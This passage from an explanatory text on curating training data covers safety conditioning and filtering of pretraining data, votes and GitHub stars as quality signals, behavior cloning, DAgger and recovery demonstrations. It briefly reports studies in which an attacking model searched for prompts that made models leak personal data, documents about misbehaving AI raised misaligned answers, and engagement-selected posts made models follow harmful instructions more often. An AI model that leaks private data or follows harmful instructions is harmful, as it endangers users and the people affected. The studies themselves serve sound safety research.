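Conditioning on "good" and "bad" markers worked much better when it started earlier. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with conditioning throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when it started halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Another language model then searched for prompts that would provoke leaks. The model conditioned from the start took ten rounds of this search to leak as much as the model conditioned only for the last tenth did after one. The attacks improved with more rounds against every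 method.

Developers now filter pretraining data for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details before pretraining, then doing separate safety training. Filtering can also remove dangerous knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. This resistance is easier to understand than good behavior, because a polite model may still be able to produce rude text, while a model that lacks facts has to learn them from scratch.

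Some bad text may also be worth keeping. Mohri and colleagues point to work suggesting that toxic pretraining text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behavior easier to remove later. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) takes a middle course, using a language model to rewrite harmful pages so that they explain the dangers. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.

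Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added examples of good behavior instead of removing bad text. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with extra documents about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not erase them. The added documents were synthetic, so a model trained this way no longer imitates only people.

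*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models can generalize from safe text to unsafe actions, and that neither filtering nor rewriting the data prevented this in its test setting. Adding written reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text did prevent it. Later training can also undo the benefit of a filter. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that fine-tuning on pictures that every automated judge had rated safe made every image generator it tested produce more unsafe images.

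## Do upvotes, stars and engagement pick out good demonstrations?

A quality classifier extends someone's existing judgment about the trusted set. Developers have often taken that judgment from votes, such as upvotes on Reddit, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and likes on social media. Votes are free and plentiful, and they come from people who chose to react. But people vote for many reasons, so a developer who selects by votes selects for all of those reasons.

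### From Reddit links to trusted sets

OpenAI used votes to build WebText, the training data for its early language model GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted varied web text, but much of Common Crawl was unintelligible, and paying people to check a full crawl would have been extremely expensive. They instead collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). This gave them 45 million links, which yielded about 8 million documents after they removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and some low-quality text. They describe the rule as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

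GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. This is a low bar, because a post starts with one point from its author and needs only two more upvotes. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modeling datasets without training on them, but the paper includes no comparison with the same model trained on unfiltered pages, so we can't tell how much of this was due to filtering by votes.

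OpenAI did not release WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made an open copy of about the same size. OpenWebText2 extended the collection to later years and other languages, and one version of it keeps the 3-point rule. The OpenWebText2 documentation calls Reddit "decentralized curation by design".

Researchers then used such collections as trusted sets for quality classifiers, with poor results in at least one careful test. When Li and colleagues compared trusted sets, OpenWebText2 came last with a score of 34.7, while a model trained with the same settings but no classifier scored 38.3. On these tests, selecting pages that resemble Reddit's favorites was worse than using no classifier. The favorites themselves may still be better training text than the pages that resemble them.

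Reddit votes were also used to build the best trusted set in that comparison, but more narrowly. Half of the set came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum for simple explanations. Li and colleagues took questions with a score of at least 0 and at least three comments. They paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, which needed at least 5 points, and chose the longest answer if there was a tie.

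The comparison includes these answers only in a mixture with OpenHermes, so it doesn't show how much the votes contributed. The format may matter more, since a question followed by a clear explanation resembles what many of the tests require. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a later filtering system, tried the same mixture.

Links between websites are another kind of vote, and they were no better as a filter. Li and colleagues divided their web text into fifths by how well linked each site was. A model trained on the most-linked fifth scored lower (26.1) than models trained on the least-linked fifth (27.1) or a random sample (27.8).

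### What a vote count adds together

A post's score is roughly

V · (u − d)

where V is the number of people who see it, u is the share of them who vote it up and d is the share who vote it down. The developer wants to know about quality, which affects u and d. But V varies far more, with the size of the forum, the hour of posting, the fame of the author and the site's ranking system.

Suppose one reader in 20 upvotes a page and nobody downvotes it. If only 20 people see the link, the page has about a 26 percent chance of getting the two upvotes it needs for WebText. If only one reader in 200 upvotes a page but 4,000 people see it, it is almost certain to get those two upvotes.

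Even the share of viewers who vote for a post combines people who learned from it, people who laughed at it and people who already agreed with it. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked developers why they had recently starred a project, and 791 replied. Many gave more than one reason. About 53 percent said they liked the project, 51 percent wanted to find it again later, and 37 percent had used it or were using it. So most respondents did not mention having used the software they starred.

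Borges and Valente also found that promotion on social media was very important for gaining stars. They warn that choosing projects by stars may favor good marketing over good engineering.

Votes also can't reflect qualities that voters don't notice. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined answers with security-related code on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and classed 785 as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

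Exposure explains part of this gap, because the insecure answers also had about twice as many views. But dividing average score by average views still gives about 3.8 points per 10,000 views for insecure answers and 2.7 for secure ones. Age may explain some of the rest, since an answer can collect votes for years and keep them after its method becomes unsafe. Users can also see right away that an answer works, while a weak encryption setting causes no visible problem. A model that imitated the top-scoring answers would learn to write code that runs but is often insecure.

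### Votes that follow earlier votes

The formula treats voters as independent, but they can usually see the current score. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news-discussion site to test whether this matters. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no change. Aral told MIT News that without such an experiment it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from quality or from earlier votes.

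The artificial upvote made later readers 32 percent more likely to vote a comment up and raised final scores by 25 percent on average. The artificial downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Herding therefore inflates scores more than it lowers them. Taylor (2013), summarizing the work in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that the final score depends on the order in which votes arrive. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a similar experiment, in which random upvotes raised the final scores of posts by 11 percent.

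This effect is small compared with differences in exposure. It would raise a comment's final score from 8 points to 10, for example. A change of that size rarely affects whether a comment clears a threshold of 3, but it can easily change which of two good answers ranks first, and the "Explain Like I'm Five" half of the trusted set uses only the top-ranked answer.

Herding can be much stronger when a site ranks items by popularity. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited more than 14,000 people to listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants couldn't see what others had chosen. The rest were split into eight groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song.

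Popularity was more unequal in the groups that could see download counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. The songs that people liked most when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. The songs in between could reach almost any level of popularity. If votes on text behave the same way, a developer can rely on them to separate very good text from very bad text, but not to rank the large amount in between.

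GitHub stars could create a similar feedback loop. In Borges and Valente's survey, 73 percent of developers said they consider a project's stars before using or contributing to it, and using a project is one of the main reasons people star it.

### Bought stars

People can also buy votes. Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches that usually start at 50, and other people trade stars or give gifts for them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects within the same 30 days.

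He and colleagues found about 6 million suspicious stars on GitHub and 18,617 projects that appeared to have run campaigns to get them. By January 2025, 90 percent of these projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. This suggests that the method mostly found real abuse, although it can't prove that any one star is fake. Judging by their names, most of the deleted projects posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and the researchers think these projects were probably spreading malware. One project, since deleted, stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. It had 111 stars, at least 109 of which looked fake.

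Fake stars made up no more than about 1 percent of all stars in any month, so their average effect on a training set is small, but the effect is much larger among newly popular projects. In July 2024, about one in six projects that received at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign. Most of these projects no longer exist, so a developer who collects the newest popular code will get more of them than one who collects code long after it appeared. A stricter threshold gives little protection, because a single purchase of 50 stars is enough to pass most thresholds a developer would set.

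### SantaCoder and the five-star filter

The BigCode project, an open collaboration on language models for code, tested whether stars identify good training data. *The Pile* and other datasets had already used stars as a filter. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tried four filters, one at a time, on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript files. One kept only files from projects with at least 5 stars. Another kept files in which comments made up between 1 and 80 percent of the text. A third removed more near-duplicates, and a fourth dropped files with unusually few characters per token, which tend to be of poor quality.

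They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on each version. In one test, the model had to fill in a missing line of a working program, and its score was the share of lines it reproduced exactly.

| Filter | Data left | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 268 GB | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| At least 5 stars | 83 GB | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Share of comments | 216 GB | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
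| More near-duplicates removed | 216 GB | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Characters per token | 254 GB | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The star filter was the worst in Java and Python and tied for worst in JavaScript. Ben Allal and colleagues report that it lowered scores on this test by 5 to 11 percentage points. On a second test, the models wrote whole functions from a description, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed hidden checks. The star filter lowered scores on that test by 3 to 6 points in every language. The comment and near-duplicate filters mostly raised scores slightly, so the researchers used both for the final model.

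Ben Allal and colleagues conclude that the starred files were worse in quality as well as fewer in number. The star filter removed over 60 percent of the data, far more than the other filters did, so in training runs of equal length the starred files had to repeat about three times as often. That repetition could explain the model's weaker results. But the model trained on starred files fell behind early in training, when neither model would have repeated much and a shortage of text should not yet have mattered.

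The early gap is good evidence that repetition was not the whole cause. Another possible cause is that starred files, even if they are good, cover a narrower range. In Borges and Valente's sample, 79 percent of the 5,000 most-starred projects were libraries, frameworks or programming tools, while the tests required short standalone functions. This explanation is only a guess, because projects with only 5 stars are much more varied than the most-starred ones. Training on a random 83 gigabytes would have shown how much of the loss came from the selection itself.

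Users also star whole projects, not individual files, so filtering by stars has the same weakness as ranking whole drives. It keeps the careless files in popular projects and discards the careful files in unknown ones. The models tested were small and from 2022, and larger ones might respond differently.

### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Social media adds a further problem, because the posts that get the most reactions may be unlike anything a developer wants a model to write. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what happens when existing language models train further on such posts. From a million public posts on Twitter, now X, they built two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each:

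- a "junk" set of posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total
- a control set of posts longer than 100 tokens that had received no reactions at all.

They used these sets to train four models that had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. They then briefly trained every model on instructions and answers, so that none would score low just because it had forgotten the answer format.

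The largest effects were in Llama 3 8B. When asked to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the version trained on control posts answered 72.1 percent correctly, and the version trained on junk answered 57.2 percent correctly. On a RULER benchmark task that involves finding the most common words in a long list, they scored 83.7 and 52.3, respectively. On most of the science questions it got wrong, the junk-trained model answered without any reasoning.

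The junk-trained version also went along with harmful instructions more than the control version did, scoring 88.8 on a test of this compared with 68.0. On multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations, it scored 47 for narcissism and 76 for psychopathy, while the control version scored 22 and 40.

The personality results are the weakest part. The original model scored only 2 for psychopathy, and training on the control posts alone raised that to 40. Training on an equal mix of junk and control posts gave a lower score, 29. In the other three models, the score never rose above about 13 in any version of this experiment. Xing and colleagues are right to treat the junk set as a risk to these models' reasoning, but their results are weaker evidence of a steady shift toward a darker personality.

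The main comparison also confounds popularity with length, because the junk posts were popular and short while the control posts were unpopular and long. Training on short posts could make a model give brief answers and lose track of long texts, whether or not the posts were popular. Xing and colleagues therefore built new pairs of sets designed to differ only in length or only in popularity. The table shows how many points higher or lower the junk version scored than the control version.

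| How the two sets differed | Science questions with reasoning | RULER, all tasks | Risk on harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and popularity | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |

Popularity damaged reasoning more than length did, while length explained most of the change in safety. Popularity and length were only weakly correlated in the collection, so the popular set was not just the short set. This doesn't show what makes popular posts harmful. The short, popular posts in the main experiment were angrier and more negative than the control posts and used "I" and "me" more. Any of these features could matter, as could the posts' topics.

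The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on a random sample of posts and on ordinary web pages from C4, a cleaned collection drawn from Common Crawl. These two comparisons show how much of the decline comes from the selection.

| Further training on | Science questions with reasoning | RULER, all tasks | Risk on harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
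| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

About half of the 20-point loss in reasoning also appeared after training on ordinary web pages, so that half came from the extra training rather than the junk. Training on random posts caused most of the loss on long texts. Choosing short, popular posts over random ones lowered scores by another 10 points in reasoning and 5 on long texts, so selecting by engagement produced a worse model than not selecting.

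A developer is also unlikely to train only on popular posts. When junk made up a fifth of the mixture and control posts the rest, scores on reasoning and long texts were almost the same as with control posts alone. The effect also varies in size between models. In a 4-billion-parameter model, training on junk alone lowered the science score only from 90.3 to 86.4.

The researchers also tried selecting posts by content, using a language model to label them as junk or high quality. Its labels agreed with those of human graders 76 percent of the time and were only weakly related to popularity. Training on posts labeled junk lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7, a smaller drop than training on short, popular posts caused. Filtering by popularity is therefore close to useless for finding posts that careful readers would call good, at least on this site.

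### When votes help

Votes work best as a low threshold. The song experiment suggests that very bad items rarely become popular, so a developer who removes only items that nobody liked will discard plenty of junk. The 3-karma rule for WebText used votes this way.

Whether a threshold is low depends on the site. A minimum of five stars would exclude more than 40 percent of the files in the SantaCoder data, because that many came from projects with no stars. Dabic, Aghajani and Bavota (2021), in *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies*, built a catalog for software researchers that included only projects with at least 10 stars. In their early checks, fewer than 5 percent of Java projects had that many. They admit that stars are a poor proxy for quality and say they chose the threshold to keep the catalog manageable. A developer should therefore judge how strict a rule is by the selected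 fraction q, not by the number of votes.

Votes are also more informative when they compare answers to the same question. Two answers in one thread have the same topic and much the same audience, so most of the difference in V disappears. The main exception is timing, because an early answer has longer to collect votes and later voters see its lead. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs Reddit comments from the same thread, keeps a pair only if the comment with the higher score was not the earlier one, so a head start cannot explain its higher score. This rule discards many pairs, but votes are so plentiful that the developer can accept the loss.

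Such pairs have been useful for training preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first trained preference models on large public collections, including votes from Reddit and the Stack Exchange sites, and then on smaller sets of direct human comparisons. The first stage reduced the number of direct comparisons the models needed to reach a given accuracy. The direct comparisons could also correct the rough sense of people's preferences that the models had learned from votes, a correction that is missing when a filter relies on votes alone.

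Expertise also helps, but perhaps less than a developer would hope. In the Stack Overflow study, 34 percent of answers by highly reputable users were insecure, compared with 45 percent of all answers. Reputation on the site comes mostly from other users' votes, so it reflects general skill at answering questions more than knowledge of security. A developer who wants secure code would do better with votes from people who had checked the answers for security flaws, but those votes are scarce and cost money to collect.

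## What is lost when only expert demonstrations are cloned?

Even if a developer could identify good driving perfectly, a policy cloned only from good drivers could still drive poorly. Good drivers stay in lane, so recordings of them hardly ever show a car with two wheels on the verge. The cloned policy makes small steering errors, and eventually one of them puts the car there. With no recoveries to copy, the policy can only extrapolate from normal driving, in which people mostly hold the wheel straight, so the car stays on the verge.

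According to *EgoRecovery* (2026), robot policies that learn only from successful demonstrations also do well from a clean start but get worse once the robot drifts off the demonstrated path.

### Why small errors compound

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will face the same kind of inputs it trained on. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that imitation breaks this assumption, because the policy's own actions determine which situations it meets next. If a clone makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, only 37 percent of its 100-step runs are free of mistakes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The outcome of the other 63 percent depends on whether the clone can recover.

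The classical bound assumes the worst. Let ε be the chance that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into, and let each step cost at most 1. Over T steps, the total cost J satisfies

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

In a task of T steps, the clone makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and a single mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps can grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues note that this quadratic growth does occur in some problems. The table shows it for a clone that makes mistakes on 0.1 percent of steps.

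| Steps in the run | Runs free of slips | Average steps off course, if it never recovers | Average steps off course, if it recovers in three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 82% | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 67% | 70.5 | 1.2 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the time off course. With recovery, it only doubles it.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

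Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to fill the gap. The developer

1. trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations
2. lets the policy act and records the situations it gets into
3. asks the expert what they would have done in each of those situations
4. adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains, and goes back to step 2.

If the clone drifts onto the verge, the expert's answer is to steer gently back, and the next policy has an example to copy. The bound becomes

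J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε measures errors in situations the learner itself reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only linearly with T. When a slip puts the car in a ditch that nobody can drive out of, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain cloning's. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee assumes the policy can achieve low error in the situations it visits, and doesn't ensure good performance from limited data.

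DAgger also produces more labels than cloning, which alone could explain its results. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trained a student policy to retrieve objects from clutter by imitating a teacher, and varied both the number of labels and the source of the situations to separate the two explanations.

| Source of the situations | Labels | Success rate |
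|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| The teacher's own runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| The student's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

More than four times as many expert demonstrations helped less than asking about the student's own situations.

People find DAgger awkward to use. A driver who has to give the correct steering angle while someone else steers the car can't feel how it responds to their own steering. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that constantly switching between the policy's actions and the expert's can also make the system oscillate. In HG-DAgger, a variant, the expert watches, takes over when the system gets into trouble, and hands back control once the system is safe. In ThriftyDAgger, another variant, the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is likely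 to fail.

### When longer runs do no harm

The classical bound treats ε as fixed, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, accounted for this in cloning that maximizes log probability, as cloning normally does. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run is at most roughly C/n, with no explicit dependence on the length of the run. Here n is the number of demonstrations, and C measures the size of the set of policies the developer chooses from.

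The expected loss doesn't grow with the length of the run if the total reward has a fixed range, but it grows linearly, as it does with DAgger, if every step can lose a point. Foster and colleagues also found that, without further assumptions, asking the expert interactively can't improve on this in the worst case.

This result requires the same network parameters to control every step, because with separate parameters for each step C would grow with T and the quadratic growth would return. It also requires a network that can represent the expert's policy. This second condition fails, for example, when a human driver reacts to a sound that the car doesn't record. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can then compound again, in language models as well as robots. Better algorithms can reduce the error, but computationally efficient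 ones can reduce it only so far. The large gain from using the student's own situations in the clutter experiment suggests that real tasks often don't meet both conditions.

Filtering can also raise the bound. Keeping only the top tenth of the drives divides n by 10, which multiplies the bound by 10 unless the better drivers are also easier to predict.

### Steering angles are harder to copy than words

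A network that outputs a steering angle is almost always slightly off, whereas one that chooses among chess moves or words can match the expert exactly, and the theory for discrete choices doesn't apply to continuous ones. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if each step increases the error by 5 percent, it is about 130 times larger after 100 steps.

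This can happen even in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two versions of the system, and the control rule that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. The learner could keep both stable by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating the expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every policy the researchers trained.

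The result for self-settling systems applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Many robots now use other kinds of policies. One common technique is action chunking, in which the policy selects a short sequence of actions and carries it out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, prevent the exponential growth of error in systems that settle by themselves. A robot arm whose low-level controller moves it to a commanded position is often such a system. A car doesn't return to its lane by itself, so chunking wouldn't solve the problem in driving.

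Simchowitz and colleagues found that when a system doesn't settle by itself, no algorithm that learns from ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid exponentially growing error in every case. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, but a strict filter tends to reduce that spread.

### What a quality filter takes out

A quality filter widens the gap in the data because it removes the runs in which people made mistakes and recovered. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 drives the driver drifted onto the verge and steered back, which added three minutes on average. A random selection of 100 drives would contain about five of these recoveries. The fastest 100 would contain about one, and the fastest ten would probably contain none. Filtering out the drives with drifting doesn't stop the clone from drifting, because it makes errors of its own.

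Scoring each action separately can distinguish a mistake from the recovery that follows. Leaving the lane has a negative advantage, while steering back from the verge has a zero or positive one, so advantage-weighted regression keeps the recovery at full weight or more. But the value function learns from few examples of cars on the verge, so its estimates are least reliable for the recoveries the developer wants to keep.

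A cruder score for single actions can make the problem worse. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a recovery as backing up to a familiar earlier position, and a correction as completing the current part of the task from there. Backing up undoes progress, so a filter that scores each stretch of motion by how much progress it makes would discard the recovery and keep only the correction.

Recoveries are rare even in unfiltered data. Hu and colleagues examined a 1 percent sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found a recovery in 3.68 percent of episodes and a correction in 16.58 percent. A developer who keeps only 100 such episodes, chosen at random, can expect fewer than four with a recovery.

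### Sloppy successes and outright failures

Whether poor demonstrations help depends partly on the policy that learns from them. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded six people of differing skill controlling a robot arm. They compared plain cloning to cloning with a network that also remembers recent steps. In one simulated task, the arm had to place a square nut on a rod.

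| Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by the better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus 100 by adequate operators | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| The same 100, plus 100 by the worst operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 200 by one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the worst operators' demonstrations hurt plain cloning but helped the network with memory. A likely reason is that people also act on what happened earlier. After a missed grasp, the arm may look much as it did on its first approach, so the demonstrations give a policy without memory different actions for what appears to be the same situation. When the developer could get more good demonstrations, adding those helped more than adding bad ones, as the last row shows.

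The worst operators' demonstrations were slow, but they also contained useful behavior. Failures that nobody corrects can be less useful. In another task, the arm had to move a can into a bin. The network with memory succeeded 92 percent of the time after training on 100 demonstrations by the worst operators, but only 70 percent after training on 100 successes by one operator mixed with 100 failures in which the operator tossed the can outside the bin. Plain cloning did slightly better on the second set (64 percent against 57), so the worst operators' data was better only for the network with memory, which could make use of sloppy demonstrations. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) also warns that adding failed runs without selection can destabilize training, and reports better results from choosing failures that complement the successes.

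Hu and colleagues deliberately collected recoveries. They first trained a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run while a person watched. When the robot seemed about to fail, the person took over, moved it back to a familiar position, and then completed that part of the task. They ended the episode there because anything later would have started from a situation the person had helped create.

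With five hours of data in total, their robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. An earlier system from another laboratory had reached 75 percent on a similar task with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The robots and setups differed, so the comparison within their own laboratory is fairer. There, the method matched the performance of training on expert demonstrations with at most half as much data. It also beat HG-DAgger, whose operators mostly pushed the task forward and seldom backed up.

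Backing up gives the robot another try. If each part of a seven-part task succeeds 60 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If the robot can reliably reset and make up to three attempts at each part, the whole task succeeds about 63 percent of the time. Getting back to a familiar position is often easier to learn than the difficult step, because the robot can retry from many positions.

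Hu and colleagues also found that success rose steadily with the number of recoveries per run. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later policies, which made more recoveries, had also trained on more data. Their successful runs in simulation took longer than those of policies that cloned full demonstrations, so a filter that ranked runs by speed would favor the style of the less reliable policies.

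### Dead ends in text

A language model can also drift, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. A wrong step in a calculation puts it in a situation that never appears in a collection of correct solutions. Much published writing is already filtered this way, because authors delete their false starts.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on artificial school mathematics problems with wrong steps inserted into the solutions, each followed immediately by a retraction and the right step. These models solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, and within the range tested, more inserted errors gave better results. The models rarely copied the errors, even though the researchers did not mask them. Light fine-tuning on corrected errors did not give the same benefit to a model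 already pretrained on clean solutions. This result is a warning for developers who plan to filter first and add corrections later, although the problems were artificial.

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained one model only on correct solutions, which show the steps to take but not how anyone found them. They trained another on the written-out searches of simple programs, including the dead ends. Although many of these searches never found an answer, the model trained on them solved about half of the test problems, while the model trained on correct solutions solved about a quarter.

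Later work found something similar in longer reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a language model on long worked solutions. Using solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percent, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained a small model on examples of habits such as checking and backtracking, then used reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right ones. Keeping only solutions with right answers may therefore discard useful demonstrations of how to work through a problem. Computer programs or other language models wrote most of the training examples in these studies, so it is less clear how much people's own rough work would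 help.

Toxic text raises a different issue, because an insult on a web forum usually has no correction after it. Mohri and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, so the researchers could suppress it by adjusting the models' internal activity during text generation. After this adjustment, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, and they kept more of their general ability.

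The benefit depends on later training or adjustment. Without it, the models trained on 4chan data produced more toxic text, as expected of models that imitate their data. The models also had only about a billion parameters, and toxicity may be easier to isolate inside a network than subtler faults such as bad advice. The result is a reason to hesitate before deleting every bad example, but it doesn't justify adding abusive text to the training data of a model that will get no further training or adjustment.

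### Keeping the recovery without copying the mistake

In existing recordings, a developer can label the mistake or drop only that part. For the 50 drives with a drift, dropping the mistake means giving zero weight to the seconds in which the car left the lane and full weight to the return. Hu and colleagues do this with their robots by training on the human part of each intervention and leaving out the robot's actions that led up to it. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which failed attempts are used only for diagnosis and the policy learns from a teacher's accepted recovery actions. Finding where the mistake ends is difficult. If the cut comes too late, the clone loses the start of the recovery, which may be the part it needs most.

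Developers can label demonstrations instead of discarding the weaker ones. With the advantage labels that Amin and colleagues used, a whole episode can stay in the training data, including mistakes and human corrections, and an error by the value function produces a wrong label without deleting anything. But the policy has to learn what the labels mean in rare situations, and it can still learn the wrong action there from a wrong label. Developers who don't trust their labels can instead train on everything and then fine-tune on the best demonstrations.

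If the developer can still collect data, adding noise is the simplest option. The driver steers as usual, in a simulator for safety, while software adds small random nudges to the wheel. The nudges push the car off course, but the recording contains only the driver's own steering, so the clone trains on examples of the driver bringing the car back. Zhang and colleagues proved that this keeps error from growing exponentially, without consulting the expert again after training, when the expert keeps the system stable and both the expert and the system respond smoothly.

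The recorded actions must be the ones without the added noise. Some demonstrations must also be free of noise, because if every run is noisy, the clone can keep an error that better fitting doesn't remove. In one simulated running task, adding simple noise did about as well as more complicated methods that collect data in several rounds.

However, noise mostly covers situations near the expert's normal path. Small nudges will put a car near the edge of its lane but won't produce examples of how to recover from a spin. They can also make people's behavior less consistent. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* found that recording more varied situations often means less consistent actions, and that variety stops helping once the data cover each situation too thinly.

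Corrections cover the situations in which the clone actually fails, but collecting them takes the most human time. *EgoRecovery* describes how, for each recovery, someone may have to cause a failure, check that it is useful, guide the robot out of it and reset the equipment. Amin and colleagues warn that taking over also disrupts the robot's run, and that even experts don't correct consistently. They found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but not for subtler improvements such as greater speed.

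*EgoRecovery* makes recovery data easier to collect by having people stage failures and make short first-person recordings of their own hands correcting them. The robot learns what to correct from these recordings and learns the exact movements from robot data. Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures are a good substitute for real ones, because each policy makes different mistakes and people may not anticipate them. Staging suits failures that any robot will encounter, such as a dropped object, but finding the errors specific to one clone requires running it and watching where it goes wrong.

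## Is filtered imitation a quantilizer?

Filtering removes some kinds of behavior from the data, such as recoveries, and makes the remaining kinds more common. Some of these may be harmful, because harm can leave a drive's score unchanged or even raise it. But a developer who keeps a tenth of the drives can raise any behavior's share of the data at most tenfold, and only by keeping every drive that contains it.

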